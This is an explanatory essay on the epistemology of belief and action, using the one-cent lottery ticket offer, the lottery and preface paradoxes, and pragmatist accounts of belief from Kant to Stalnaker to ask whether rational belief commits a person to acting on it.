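# Does rational belief require acting on it? Lottery tickets and other unsettled beliefs

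## The question, the ticket and the basic concepts

An open question in epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge and belief, is how people's beliefs are connected to their actions. People form beliefs in response to evidence, and those beliefs help explain their behaviour. For example, a man who carries an umbrella under a clear sky presumably believes that it will rain. This suggests that anyone who believes something on good grounds should be ready to act on it, but people seem to hold many beliefs on which they would not act. A lottery player believes that her ticket will lose but refuses to sell it for a cent, and a traveller believes that her flight leaves from Terminal 7 but checks anyway. Philosophers disagree about whether such people really hold these beliefs, whether they ought to, and whether a rational belief commits a person to acting as if it were true.

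### The one-cent offer

A fair lottery has a million tickets and one prize of $500,000. A woman holds one ticket and values it only as a chance at the prize. She knows the odds and has no inside information. Before the draw, someone offers her one cent for the ticket.

If the ticket is going to lose, she does better to sell it, since she ends up with a cent instead of nothing. But going by the odds, she does better to keep it.

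| | Ticket loses (probability 0.999999) | Ticket wins (probability 0.000001) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the ticket | nothing | $500,000 | 50 cents |
| Sell the ticket | 1 cent | 1 cent | 1 cent |

To find the expected value of an option, one multiplies the value of each possible result by its probability and adds the products. Keeping the ticket has an expected value of one millionth of $500,000, or 50 cents, which is fifty times the offer.

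Whether selling is the better choice depends on how sure she is that the ticket will lose. Let *c* be that confidence, from 0 to 1. Keeping the ticket is then worth (1 − *c*) × $500,000, and selling it is worth $0.01. Selling is better only when (1 − *c*) × 500,000 is less than 0.01, so 1 − *c* must be less than 0.00000002, and *c* must be above 0.99999998. She would have to put her chance of winning below one in fifty million, but the actual chance is one in a million, which is fifty times higher.

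The calculation assumes that money is worth the same to her in large and small amounts, which is probably not quite true, but the result does not depend on this assumption. Even if the prize were worth no more to her than 100,000 separate dollars, the ticket would still be worth ten cents.

The example comes from John Hawthorne's 2004 book *Knowledge and Lotteries*, and later writers have varied the numbers. Hawthorne and Stanley, in *Knowledge and Action*, use 10,000 tickets and a $5,000 prize, and they call it "absurd" to reason from "I will lose" to the conclusion that one ought to sell. Hill and Schechter, in *Hawthorne’s Lottery Puzzle and the Nature of Belief*, use ten million tickets and a $5 million prize. The ticket is worth 50 cents in both versions. Brown (2008), in *Subject-Sensitive Invariantism and the Knowledge Norm for Practical Reasoning*, supposes that the ticket has already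 lost but nobody has announced the result. The holder's belief is then true, but her reasoning looks no better, so the fault cannot be that she starts from a false belief.

### Belief, suspension and credence

In *Lotteries, Knowledge, and Rational Belief*, Douven observes that people talk about their beliefs in two ways. Sometimes they say that they believe something, disbelieve it or are agnostic about it. At other times they say how convinced they are.

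Talk of outright belief treats belief as all-or-nothing. The holder believes outright that her ticket will lose if she thinks it will lose, rather than merely that it has a certain chance of losing. She disbelieves it if she thinks the ticket will win. She suspends judgment if she takes neither view, and she can do that even when she is clear about the odds.

Credence is a person's degree of confidence in a proposition, from 0 (no confidence) to 1 (certainty). If the holder follows the odds, her credence that the ticket will lose is 0.999999.

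Outright belief and credence differ in what it takes to be wrong. If the ticket wins, a holder who believed outright that it would lose was mistaken. If she only had a credence of 0.999999 that it would lose, it is much less clear that she made any mistake, since she had left room for this result. In *Belief without Credence*, Carter, Jarvis and Rubin (2016) say that a person whose credence in rain is 0.3 is not incorrect in any obvious sense if the day stays dry. They see no reason why that should change at 0.9, which differs only in degree. Some philosophers nevertheless hold that outright belief is just high credence. They have to deal with the contradiction that Henry Kyburg derived in 1961 from beliefs about a lottery that is certain to have a winner.

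### Acting as if the ticket will lose

Decision theory, the formal study of rational choice, works with credences. Its standard principle is that a rational person chooses the option with the greatest expected utility. Expected utility is calculated like expected value, but with a measure of how much she wants each result in place of money. Hawthorne and Stanley point out that knowledge plays no role in this theory. Outright belief plays no role either, since the ticket holder's credence and desires are enough to determine that she should keep the ticket.

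To connect outright belief with choice, philosophers use two further notions, which Ross and Schroeder (2011) define in *Belief, Credence, and Pragmatic Encroachment*. A person acts as if a proposition *p* is true when she chooses the option that is best if *p* is true. The ticket holder acts as if her ticket will lose when she sells it for a cent. A person treats *p* as true when she uses *p* as a premise in her reasoning and ignores the possibility that *p* is false. The ticket holder treats it as true that her ticket will lose when she reasons that the ticket is worthless, so a cent is a gain.

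A person can act as if something is true without treating it as true. Suppose the offer is a dollar. One holder calculates that her ticket's expected value is 50 cents, so she sells. She acts as if the ticket will lose, since she would also sell if she supposed that it would, but she doesn't treat this as true, because her calculation includes the chance of winning. Another holder tells herself that the ticket will lose and also sells, but her reasoning would have led her to accept even a cent. Hawthorne and Stanley discuss a similar sale, in which someone offers five dollars for a ticket worth two. They judge that selling is right but that "I will lose" is a bad reason to sell.

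Treating the ticket as a loser is not always a mistake. Hill and Schechter describe Dan, who is working out whether he can afford a sailboat and wonders whether to allow for his lottery ticket. His friend rightly tells him to ignore it. Dan can see beforehand that such a small chance won't change his conclusion, and leaving it out saves him effort. Hill and Schechter think most decisions are like this one, because people seldom stand to gain or lose much by a single choice. Their test also suggests that the careless seller in the dollar case went wrong by not comparing the dollar with what the chance is worth, since nobody can tell that a dollar is a good price without first making that comparison.

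### The argument from the ticket

With these notions in hand, the case yields a short argument:

1. The holder rationally believes that her ticket will lose.
2. It is not rational for her to act as if it will lose, by selling it for a cent.
3. So a person can rationally believe something when it is not rational for her to act as if it is true.

The arithmetic supports premise 2, and hardly anyone disputes it. Premise 1 rests on the high probability of losing. People rationally believe that they will be at work on Monday or that a friend still lives in Leeds, even though the chance of error is surely greater than one in a million.

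The holder believes that her ticket will lose, and also that if it will lose, she would do better to sell it. She should therefore conclude that she would do better to sell. The uncomfortable result is that she rationally keeps the ticket even though her own beliefs imply that this is worse. Carter and colleagues give the example of a car owner who can insure against theft for five years for ten dollars. She rationally believes that nobody will steal her car and that without a theft the insurance would be a waste of money, yet she rationally buys it.

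Fantl and McGrath (2002) had used the same chain of reasoning in *Evidence, Pragmatics, and Justification* to argue that knowledge does make action rational. If a person knows that *p*, and knows that if *p* then a certain act is best, she can hardly fail to know that the act is best, and then it is rational for her to do it. The ticket poses no great threat to that argument, since almost everyone finds it intuitive that the holder does not know that she has lost, as Nagel (2018) notes in *The Psychological Dimension of the Lottery Paradox*. The ticket is a harder case for belief, because there is no such agreement about whether she may rationally believe that she has lost.

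### Three replies

Some philosophers reject premise 1. They may say that the holder believes only that her ticket will very probably lose, and takes no view on whether it will, or that she does believe it will lose but shouldn't. Dana Nelkin takes the second view in her chapter of Douven's collection, arguing that it is never rational to believe something solely because its statistical probability is high. She contrasts the holder's belief with her own belief that she will be in Munich next month. Flights get cancelled and volcanoes erupt, so Nelkin's belief is more likely to be false than the holder's, but it rests on her plans and her ticket receipt as well as on statistics. Fantl and McGrath also deny that the holder is justified, in their sense of having evidence good enough for knowledge.

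Philosophers disagree about whether common sense supports this reply. Nagel reports that Julia Staffel finds it intuitive that such beliefs are irrational, while Hawthorne, Daniel Rothschild and Levi Spectre find it intuitive that they are reasonable. A more serious difficulty is that the puzzle extends beyond lotteries. The traveller who checks her terminal, a case from Beddor in *Unsettled Belief*, presumably relies on her memory of the booking, so a ban on beliefs with purely statistical support does not rule out her belief.

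A different reply grants that the holder believed her ticket would lose until the offer came. According to Ganson (2008), in *Evidentialism and Pragmatic Constraints on Outright Belief*, a person believes something outright only if her credence is high enough for her to be willing to act on it in her current circumstances. In the morning, none of the holder's decisions depends on her tiny chance of winning, so a credence of 0.999999 is high enough. When the stranger makes his offer at noon, she would need a credence above 0.99999998, so she no longer believes that the ticket will lose. If he withdraws the offer, the belief returns. On this account, premises 1 and 2 are never true at the same moment, and a person is always willing to act on what she believes outright. The drawback is that the holder's belief comes and goes while her evidence and confidence stay exactly the same.

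The remaining option is to accept the conclusion and weaken the link between belief and action. Its defenders disagree about how far to weaken it. For Ross and Schroeder, a believer is automatically disposed to treat what she believes as true, but this disposition is overridden when she can plainly see what she would lose by being wrong. Hill and Schechter accept that the holder even knows her ticket will lose, but say she should not use that knowledge as a premise when someone offers her a cent for it. Beddor goes furthest and denies that ordinary belief involves regarding a question as closed.

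Anyone who takes this approach must explain what else makes it rational to keep the ticket. Carter and colleagues argue that if a person rationally does what is worse according to her own beliefs, some other state of mind must put her in a position to see that the act is rational. Credence is the obvious candidate, but if it plays that role, one may wonder what outright belief is for.

### A claim about the mind and a claim about rationality

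Philosophers who link belief to action may be making either of two claims. The psychological claim is that believing *p* consists, at least in part, in being disposed to act as if *p*. The normative claim is that if it is rational for a person to believe *p*, it is rational for her to act as if *p*.

Weatherson (2005), in *Can We Do Without Pragmatic Encroachment?*, starts from a simple version of the psychological claim. A person believes *p* if and only if she prefers as if *p*, meaning that supposing *p* is true would not change her preferences among her options. The ticket holder prefers keeping the ticket to selling it, but if she supposes that it will lose, she prefers selling it, so by this measure she does not believe that it will lose. Weatherson counts only options that are really open to the person and that she takes seriously. Without some such limit, almost nobody would believe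 anything about the world, because for nearly any proposition we can imagine a bet on it that a sensible person would refuse.

Fantl and McGrath's principle, which Weatherson quotes, is the normative claim that a person is justified in believing *p* only if it is rational for her to prefer as if *p*. Their later book, *Knowledge in an Uncertain World*, puts it more strongly. According to the review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the book defends the principle that if someone is justified in believing *p*, then *p* is warranted enough to justify her in doing anything at all. So if the ticket holder may believe that she will lose, her losing is well enough supported to justify selling the ticket for a cent. Her losing is not that well supported, so she may not believe that she will lose.

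The ticket argument, as set out above, applies directly to the normative claim. An argument against the psychological claim would instead need the premises that the holder believes her ticket will lose and that she has no disposition to sell it. She would not need to be rational, so the example would work just as well if a bad dream had convinced her that the ticket would lose and she still refused to sell it. But her refusal alone does not show that she lacks the disposition. A vase packed in bubble wrap is still fragile, and Beddor notes that a defender of the psychological claim can say something similar about a believer whose circumstances keep her from acting on her belief.

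One can accept either claim without the other. Someone might think that belief has no built-in tendency to produce action and still hold that people ought not to believe what they could not rationally act on. But Weatherson shows how the normative claim can derive from the psychological one. If believing *p* is just preferring as if *p*, then being justified in believing *p* is just being justified in having those preferences.

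Suppose that the odds can justify outright belief, and compare two women with lottery tickets and the same evidence, only one of whom has received the offer. Fantl and McGrath's account and Weatherson's both deny that the woman with the offer has a justified belief that her ticket will lose, but for different reasons. On Fantl and McGrath's account, the offer prevents her evidence from justifying the belief. On Weatherson's, the evidence justifies the same credence in both women, but the offer prevents hers from amounting to belief.

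## The lottery and preface paradoxes

The simplest account of how outright belief relates to credence is the threshold view, on which a person believes a proposition when her credence in it is above some level short of 1, such as 0.99. Philosophers also call the view Lockean, after John Locke, who thought that assent should be proportionate to the evidence. According to Littlejohn (2024), the view is appealing partly because the mind may not need two separate systems for representing the world if beliefs are just high credences.

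The threshold view can be a claim about what belief is or about when belief is rational. The second claim, which Douven calls the Lockean Thesis, is that it is rational to believe something if and only if it is rational to have a credence in it above the threshold. The ticket holder's credence that she will lose is 0.999999, which seems high enough on either version. But a problem arises when she considers the other tickets.

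### A thousand tickets

Henry Kyburg's lottery paradox, from 1961, sets three principles against each other:

1. High probability suffices for belief: if a proposition's probability is above the threshold, it is rational to believe it.
2. Conjunction closure: whoever rationally believes *p* and rationally believes *q* may rationally believe "*p* and *q*".
3. No contradictions: it is never rational to believe something that one knows to be contradictory.

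Suppose a fair lottery has 1,000 tickets and exactly one winner, and the threshold is 0.99. Ticket 1 has a 0.999 probability of losing, so by the first principle someone who knows the odds may believe that it will lose. She may believe the same of ticket 2, and by conjunction closure she may then believe that tickets 1 and 2 will both lose. By adding the remaining tickets one at a time, she may come to believe that every ticket will lose. She also knows that one ticket will win, so by conjunction closure she may believe that every ticket will lose and one will win, which the third principle forbids.

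A higher threshold does not help, because the paradox returns with a larger lottery. In a lottery with *n* tickets, each has a probability of 1 − 1/*n* of losing, which exceeds a threshold *t* whenever *n* > 1/(1 − *t*). A threshold of 0.99 fails with 101 tickets, and one of 0.999999 fails with 1,000,001.

The probability that the first *k* of the 1,000 tickets will all lose is 1 − *k*/1,000. For nine tickets it is 0.991, for ten it is 0.99, which is no longer above the threshold, and for 500 it is 0.5. So if belief also requires a probability above the threshold, conjunction closure conflicts with that requirement at the tenth ticket, long before it produces a contradiction. Lissia's *Cut-off points for the rational believer* states the paradox using a threshold that is both sufficient and necessary. One should then believe that all the tickets will lose, because closure requires it, and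 should not believe it, because its probability is zero. The third principle then needs no separate defence, since every contradiction has a probability of zero.

### A book with errors

David Makinson published a companion puzzle, the preface paradox, in 1965. A historian has written a book containing 300 claims, each of which she has checked carefully and believes. But readers have found mistakes in all her previous books, so she writes in the preface that this one surely contains mistakes too. She seems reasonable in believing each claim, and also in believing that at least one of them is false. By conjunction closure, it would then be reasonable for her to believe that the whole book is true and that it contains an error.

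Suppose that each claim has a probability of 0.99 and that the claims are independent, so that an error in one makes an error in another no more or less likely. The probability that all 300 are true is then 0.99^300, or about 0.05, so the historian can be about 95% confident that she has made at least one mistake. With 500 claims, she could be more than 99% confident. These figures depend on independence. If all the claims came from one chronicle and were true or false together, the whole book would be as probable as a single claim, but a book that draws on many archives is closer to the independent case.

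The two paradoxes challenge different halves of the threshold view. Many people are reluctant to say outright that a given lottery ticket will lose. Someone who shares this reluctance and wants to keep conjunction closure can conclude that a probability of 0.999 is not sufficient for rational belief. Few people feel the same reluctance about the historian's claims, which she has researched and is prepared to publish. If she may believe each claim, then by closure she may believe their conjunction, although its probability is only 0.05. This suggests that a high probability is not necessary for rational belief either.

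Anyone who draws this second conclusion has to reinterpret the preface. If the historian believes that her whole book is true, she cannot also rationally believe that it contains a mistake. Perhaps she believes only that a mistake is very probable. But people who write such prefaces seem to mean what they write, and their record supports them. Alternatively, some of the historian's beliefs about the past could be irrational, but nothing marks out which ones. Littlejohn discusses Sam Carter's suggestion that it is indeterminate which beliefs are irrational in such cases, and replies that this makes rationality either objectionably arbitrary or dependent on facts outside the thinker's perspective.

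### Giving up conjunction closure

Kyburg gave up conjunction closure. So did Richard Foley, a prominent defender of the threshold view, who accepted that a person can rationally hold beliefs that she knows cannot all be true. This is possible because small risks of error add up. In the lottery with 1,000 tickets, someone who believes of each ticket that it will lose, and also believes that one ticket will win, has 1,001 beliefs, of which 1,000 are true. If she suspended judgment about the tickets, she would avoid one error but give up 999 true beliefs. The historian would lose even more by suspending judgment on everything in her book.

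However, Kyburg and Foley must reject more than conjunction closure. Nelkin's version of the paradox relies instead on the principle that it cannot be rational to believe several things that one recognises as inconsistent. Someone who holds the 1,001 beliefs violates this principle even if she never combines them. They therefore need to say that an inconsistent collection of beliefs is sometimes acceptable, although belief in a contradiction never is. According to Douven, very few philosophers have proposed allowing belief in an outright contradiction.

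Douven and Williamson (2006), in *Generalizing the Lottery Paradox*, report that most philosophers now find the rejection of closure too drastic, and they explain the problem with it. Suppose that a proposition is rationally acceptable when one can reach it from the evidence by good reasoning, whether deductive or not. Someone who has reached both *p* and *q* should be able to use them as premises and conclude "*p* and *q*". If she could not build on her earlier conclusions, they ask, "what use are chains of non-deductive reasoning?" They grant that closure fails on some other meanings of "acceptable". If the word meant only that the evidence does not rule a proposition out, then when the weather is uncertain, "it will rain" and "it will not rain" would each be acceptable, but their conjunction would not. That meaning is too weak to be what people have in mind when they call a belief rational.

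The problem is smaller for short arguments. The probability that a conjunction is false is never greater than the sum of the probabilities that its parts are false. Two premises with a probability of 0.999 each therefore have a joint probability of at least 0.998, which is still above 0.99. A detective can usually combine two well-supported beliefs about a burglary safely, but may not be able to combine fifty. In his chapter of Douven's collection, Gerhard Schurz proposes probabilistic limits on closure in practical contexts. Such limits let people combine beliefs in most everyday reasoning, but the detective can no longer rely on a belief simply because she rationally holds it. She also needs to keep track of its probability, which requires credence.

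### Taking a stand

Giving up closure protects the threshold view from both paradoxes, but Fantl and McGrath have an objection that does not depend on closure. It relies on the point, noted earlier, that a false belief is a mistake while a high credence in a falsehood need not be. If a woman has a credence of 0.99 that a bridge is open, and it turns out to be closed, she can say that she took no stand on the matter. Someone who believed the bridge was open cannot say this, so a credence of 0.99 cannot be the same thing as a belief. The same argument applies to any other credence below 1.

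A defender of the threshold view can answer that the woman is not entitled to her excuse. If a friend had asked whether she thought the bridge was open, she would probably have said yes, and when it turned out to be closed she would have had to admit she was wrong. This reply has some force, but it still seems possible to have the credence and withhold the belief, like a ticket holder who says only that she will very probably lose.

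The objection applies only to the claim that belief is high credence. Someone could accept that belief is a separate state of mind, in which a person takes a stand, and still hold that it is rational to take a stand on whatever is probable enough. The lottery paradox is a problem for this normative claim, and several philosophers have tried to keep most of the claim by making an exception for lottery tickets.

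### Making an exception for lottery tickets

Under each of their proposals, it is rational to believe a proposition if its probability is above the threshold, unless a special condition, called a defeater, applies to it. The defeater should apply to "ticket 1 will lose" and to few other propositions. In simplified form, John Pollock's version excludes any proposition that belongs to a minimally inconsistent set of highly probable propositions. A set is minimally inconsistent if its members cannot all be true but would be consistent if any one were removed. Given that one ticket must win, the 1,000 propositions "ticket 1 will lose", "ticket 2 will lose", and so on form such a set. Sharon Ryan and Douven had proposed similar conditions.

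Douven and Williamson show that these conditions exclude almost everything. Take any proposition that is probable but not certain, such as that it will rain in Bergen this month. For each of the 1,000 tickets, form the claim "either it will not rain in Bergen this month or this ticket will lose". Each claim has a probability of at least 0.999, because the second half alone is that probable. If it does rain, the claims can all be true only if every ticket loses, which is impossible, so together they are inconsistent with rain. But they are consistent with one another, since they are all true if it stays dry. The proposition that it will rain therefore belongs to a minimally inconsistent set of highly probable propositions, and the defeater applies to it. The same argument works for every proposition with a probability below 1, so the exception meant for lottery tickets rules out believing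 anything uncertain.

One might repair the condition by applying the defeater only to sets whose members lower each other's probabilities, as in the lottery, where learning that one ticket will lose makes it slightly less probable that another will. This handles the lottery, but Douven and Williamson reply with what is in effect a version of the preface. They take a collection of independent, highly probable propositions and add the claim that at least one of them is false, which is also highly probable if the collection is large enough. The repaired defeater does not apply to this set, because its independent members do not lower one another's probabilities. One may therefore believe all of it, and conjunction closure again yields a contradiction.

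Their general result covers every defeater that can be defined purely in terms of logic and probability. A fair die illustrates the proof. Suppose a formal rule allows the belief that the die will not land on six. Nothing in logic or probability distinguishes six from the other faces, so the rule must also allow the belief that the die will not land on one, and likewise for two, three, four and five. By closure, one may then believe that the die will land on no face at all. The proof extends this to any uncertain proposition in a finite space of equally probable possibilities. Such a proposition is false in at least one possibility. Swapping that possibility with each of the others in turn produces a family of propositions with the same formal properties, so a rule that allows belief in the first must allow belief in all of them. Yet in every possibility at least one of them is false, so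 together they are contradictory.

Making the rule depend on how a proposition became probable also helps little. Douven and Williamson derive a nearly as bad result for people who update their probabilities by learning facts with certainty, namely that it is rational to accept something with a probability of zero. Their result may not cover experiences that make nothing certain, such as glimpsing a cloth by candlelight and finding it more probable that the cloth is green, but they doubt that the standard rule for updating in such cases has much epistemic importance.

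The general result assumes that the possibilities are finite in number and equally probable. In reply, *The Lottery Paradox Generalized?* accepts the refutation of the particular proposals but denies that the general theorem has the same force. It argues that the theorem really describes the class of lottery propositions for lotteries with equal chances. This objection seems fair, since when all possibilities are equally probable, every uncertain proposition resembles a bet on a lottery, and a defender of the exception could exclude them all. But the assumption may not be essential. Smith argues in *A Generalised Lottery Paradox for Infinite Probability Spaces* that a very similar result holds under much weaker assumptions.

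None of this affects exceptions that depend on the kind of evidence a person has. Nelkin's claim that odds alone never justify belief is one such exception, because different kinds of evidence can support the same probability.

### Dividing up the possibilities

Hannes Leitgeb's stability theory keeps both conjunction closure and a form of the threshold view. In Lissia's formulation, one should believe a proposition if and only if its probability stays above 0.5 no matter which proposition consistent with it one supposes. Which suppositions count depends on how the person divides up the possibilities.

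Suppose first that she distinguishes 1,000 possibilities, one for each ticket that might win. The proposition that ticket 1 will lose has a probability of 0.999. But if she supposes that the winner is either ticket 1 or ticket 2, which is consistent with ticket 1 losing, that probability falls to exactly 0.5. The proposition is not stable, so she should not believe it. The same test rules out every other proposition that is less than certain, because each is false if some ticket wins and true if some other ticket wins, and she can suppose that the winner is one of those two. She should believe only what is certain, such as that some ticket will win.

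Now suppose she distinguishes only two possibilities, that ticket 1 will win and that it will lose. She cannot single out tickets 1 and 2 with this division, so she cannot make the supposition that caused the trouble. The proposition that ticket 1 will lose passes the test, and she may believe it. Conjunction closure holds within each division. According to Leitgeb, the paradox comes from combining beliefs from three different divisions, one about ticket 1, one about ticket 2, and one that some ticket will win.

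The drawback, as Douven notes, is that rational belief becomes sensitive to context. A woman who asks whether her ticket will win may believe that it will lose, but if she then asks which ticket will win, she must stop believing this, although she has learned nothing new. Staffel (2016) examines whether the theory can satisfy those who think it is irrational to believe any lottery proposition. The theory clearly permits such a belief on the two-way division. That division is also the natural one for someone considering an offer of a cent for her ticket, so she may believe that the ticket will lose even when selling it would be a mistake. The theory therefore removes the contradiction but does not resolve the conflict between belief and action.

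*A semantics for weak, question-sensitive belief* (Jovićević 2025) develops a more permissive account, on which belief is like a best guess at the answer to a question. An urn contains 45 blue marbles, 30 green, 15 red and 10 yellow, and someone draws one at random. If the question is what colour the marble is, and the answer has to name a single colour, it seems reasonable to believe that it is blue. If the question is whether the marble is blue, it seems reasonable to believe that it is not. The probabilities are the same, but the questions offer different alternatives.

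In Jovićević's model, a person compares answers that are equally specific. An answer dominates if it is more than *t* times as probable as each of its rivals. A higher *t* represents greater caution. The person's strongest belief is the most specific answer that dominates, and she believes everything that follows from it. If *t* is 1, she believes that the marble is blue, because 0.45 is more than 0.30. If *t* is 1.6, blue no longer dominates green, and she looks for a less specific answer. "Blue or green" has a probability of 0.75, and its closest rival, "green or red", has 0.45. Since 0.75 is more than 1.6 times 0.45, she believes that the marble is blue or green.

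The model gives much the same results for the lottery as Leitgeb's theory does. When the question is which ticket will win, every answer that leaves out a ticket has equally probable rivals, so she believes only that some ticket will win. When the question is whether ticket 1 will win, she believes that it will lose, unless *t* is 999 or more. Her beliefs about a single question all follow from one answer, so they obey conjunction closure, but her beliefs about different questions can contradict each other.

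The model also allows someone to believe that the marble is blue when the probability of blue is 0.45, far below any plausible threshold for belief. Douven thinks it would be utterly unreasonable to claim to believe something while regarding its negation as more likely, as this person would. Jovićević takes no position on how this kind of belief relates to what other philosophers call full belief. In any case, the belief is a poor guide to betting, because a dollar bet on blue at even odds has an expected loss of ten cents.

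### Where to draw the line

Lissia argues that all these responses share a drawback that the lottery makes hard to see. She compares the lottery with the sorites, the ancient paradox of the heap. Zero grains of sand do not make a heap, and adding one grain never seems to turn a non-heap into a heap. Repeating this step 1,000 times leads to the conclusion that 1,000 grains do not make a heap.

The lottery has the same structure. "Ticket 10 will lose" is logically equivalent to "if the winner is not among the first nine tickets, it is not among the first ten", provided the conditional counts as false only when its first part is true and its second part false. That happens only if ticket 10 wins. The 1,000 beliefs about losing tickets form a chain from the trivial truth that the winner is not among the first zero tickets to the absurd claim that it is not among all 1,000. To keep conjunction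 closure and avoid the absurdity, one must refuse to believe at least one link. This may seem harmless in the lottery, but if each link in the chain about sand is also highly probable without being certain, someone who keeps closure must refuse to believe, for some number of grains, that one more makes no difference. Lissia finds this much harder to accept, and she thinks that the two cases need the same treatment. This last step is open to question, because uncertainty about a vague word like "heap" may not work like uncertainty about a draw.

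People who give up closure can believe every link, but they too have to draw a line somewhere. With a threshold of 0.99, it is rational to believe that none of the first nine tickets will win, but one has to suspend judgment about whether any of the first ten will. According to Lissia, the only way to avoid such a line would be to revise the familiar norms of belief and also give up modus ponens, the rule that allows one to infer *q* from *p* and "if *p* then *q*". Most people would rather accept the line. It is awkward to attach great practical significance to it, however, because adding the tenth ticket changes the probability by only one in a thousand.

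### The owner of every ticket

Suppose that one woman owns all the tickets in the earlier lottery, which has a million tickets and a prize of $500,000. A buyer offers her a cent for each. She believes that the first ticket will lose, so she sells it. She does the same with each of the others. She has then received $10,000 for tickets that together were certain to bring her $500,000.

The difference of $490,000, spread over a million sales, comes to 49 cents a ticket, which is also the expected loss of a woman who owns one ticket and sells it for a cent. Someone who owns every ticket and sells them all at that price is certain to lose an average of 49 cents a ticket. Expected value may seem a strange measure for the woman with one ticket, since hers is worth either nothing or a fortune. But the total loss is the same if the tickets belong to a million different people. If each sells for a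 cent because she believes her own ticket will lose, the buyer pays $10,000 and collects the prize.

Giving up conjunction closure does not help the owner. If she sells each ticket because she believes it will lose, she sells them all, even if she never combines those beliefs and remains certain that one ticket will win. Giving it up does help the historian. Suppose she can hire a fact-checker before her book goes to press. The fee would be wasted if the book had no errors, so if closure let her rationally believe that it had none, it would be foolish to act on that belief by not hiring the checker. Without closure, she can believe each claim, doubt that they are all true, and hire the checker.

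Selling the tickets at a cent each is foolish because of the price, not because the owner's beliefs are inconsistent. If the buyer offered a dollar for each ticket, the owner could make the same million sales with the same beliefs, and she would receive $1,000,000 for a prize of $500,000.

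## Belief as a readiness to act

Philosophers tested what a person believes by her readiness to act on it long before anyone wrote about lottery paradoxes. By that test, a woman who won't sell her ticket for a cent does not fully believe that it will lose. Some of these philosophers went further and held that to believe something is to be ready to act on it.

### Kant's bet

Immanuel Kant proposed betting as a test of belief in his *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781). A man who seems to have no fear of being wrong might happily bet one ducat, a gold coin, on his opinion, but not ten, because the larger sum makes him notice that he could be mistaken. If he imagined staking his whole life's happiness, he would find that he was not nearly sure enough to do so. Kant concludes that practical beliefs have degrees, and that the interests at stake reveal how strong they are. His example of someone with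 a practical belief is a doctor who must treat a patient in danger without knowing the illness. The doctor judges from the symptoms that it is consumption and treats it as such, while recognising that someone else might make a better diagnosis.

Merle (2025) points out in *Kant's wager?* that the betting test works in only one direction. If firm belief makes a person willing to bet, then refusing a bet shows that he lacks firm belief, but accepting one does not show that he has it. H. H. Price gives an example of betting without belief in his Gifford lecture *The Dispositional Analysis*. One of his teachers at Oxford bet on a horse because its name was Aristotle, although he had no opinion about whether it would win.

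Accepting the one-cent offer is a bet, since the holder gives up a chance of $500,000 to gain a cent. By Kant's test, her refusal shows that her belief is not firm enough to bet on those terms. It may still be firm enough for almost everything else she does.

### Maps by which we steer

Kant treated action as evidence of belief, but the Scottish philosopher Alexander Bain made it part of what belief is. He argued in 1859 that the word has no meaning except in relation to what people do. In his example, a thirsty animal with water at its lips can drink without believing anything. But seeing a distant stream does not relieve its thirst, so if it runs there, it must expect the water to help. Bain calls this expectation belief. He also thought that the real opposite of belief is doubt, not disbelief. A man at a fork is ready to walk if he believes that one road leads home or disbelieves that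 the other does. If he is in doubt, he does not know which way to go.

Charles Sanders Peirce, the founder of American pragmatism, built on this idea. He held that a belief is a habit that prepares a person to behave in a certain way when the occasion arises, even if it doesn't make her do anything now. A note to *La creencia*, a Spanish translation of Bain's 1868 chapter on belief, recommends the chapter as a key to Peirce's views.

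In the 1920s the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey described a belief as a map by which we steer. A map guides people without telling them where to go, and the same one serves a man hurrying to the station and a man avoiding it. Ramsey also worked out how to measure the strength of a belief from a person's actions. A traveller at a crossroads thinks that the left-hand road is probably right, and she sees someone across the fields whom she could ask. Suppose that taking the wrong road would cost her an hour. If her credence in the left-hand road is 0.9, asking saves her an expected 0.1 × 60 = 6 minutes, so it is worth a detour of up to six minutes. Ramsey reasons in the other direction, from the detour to the credence:

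credence = 1 − (longest detour she would make ÷ cost of taking the wrong road)

If she would walk at most six minutes to ask, her credence is 1 − 6/60, or 0.9. By the same reasoning, it can be worthwhile for the traveller to check her terminal even if she is 99% sure of it, because a glance at the departures board takes a few seconds.

R. B. Braithwaite gave the view a simple form in an article of 1932–33. As Price reports it, a person believes a proposition when she entertains it (has it in mind) and is disposed to act as if it were true. The first condition is needed because people can act as if a proposition were true without having it in mind. For centuries before anyone had heard of vitamins, people who ate healthy diets acted as if a diet rich in vitamins was good for them, but they could not have believed it.

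In his 1984 book *Inquiry*, Robert Stalnaker holds that a person believes *p* if she is disposed to do what would generally get her what she wants, whatever that is, provided that *p* and her other beliefs are true. On his matching definition of desire, quoted in *On Desire 2018. Part 02* (2018), she desires *p* if she is disposed to do what would generally make *p* true, provided that her beliefs are correct, whatever they may be. Each definition mentions the other state, so an observer can't use either definition alone to identify a belief or a desire.

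### Why one failure to act proves little

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* gives an example of how belief and desire together lead to action. Jay wants to avoid Sally and hears that she will be at a party, so we expect him to stay away. If he wanted to see her, the same belief would lead him to go. We can therefore infer little about what he believes from his staying away unless we know what he wants.

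How a person acts on a belief also depends on their other beliefs. Price describes a man who firmly believes that toadstools are poisonous but eats one at breakfast because he takes it for a mushroom. Another man says that coal gas and air form an explosive mixture, yet when he smells something odd in his cellar, he strikes a match and causes an explosion. It would be rash to conclude that he never believed what he said. He may have wanted to blow up the house for the insurance money, failed to recognise the smell of gas, or panicked. Price notes that we have the phrase "losing one's head" for people who fail to act on what they believe.

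These examples protect the view from easy refutation but also make it harder to state. A man acts on his belief about toadstools only if he believes that there is a toadstool on his plate, so a definition of belief in terms of action seems to need the concept of belief again. Price starts his solution from Ramsey's remark that we draw conclusions from our beliefs as well as acting on them. For Price, a person who believes *p* has added it to her stock of premises and is disposed to use it in working out what to do. This comes close to the modern view that belief closes a question. Stalnaker can avoid this circularity differently, by taking all of a person's beliefs and desires together and asking whether they fit her overall pattern of behaviour.

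The evidence for a belief has to come from many actions. Price describes a man who says that nobody can work well without a good night's sleep, yet repeatedly plays bridge until half past one before a heavy day. His many late nights give us reason to doubt that he believes what he says, though a single one would prove nothing.

### Why the ticket holder is different

None of these excuses applies to the ticket holder. She wants money, understands the offer and has not panicked. Her other beliefs do not excuse her either, since selling is still better if the ticket had one chance in a million of winning but will lose. According to Stalnaker's formula, if she believes that her ticket will lose, she should be disposed to sell it.

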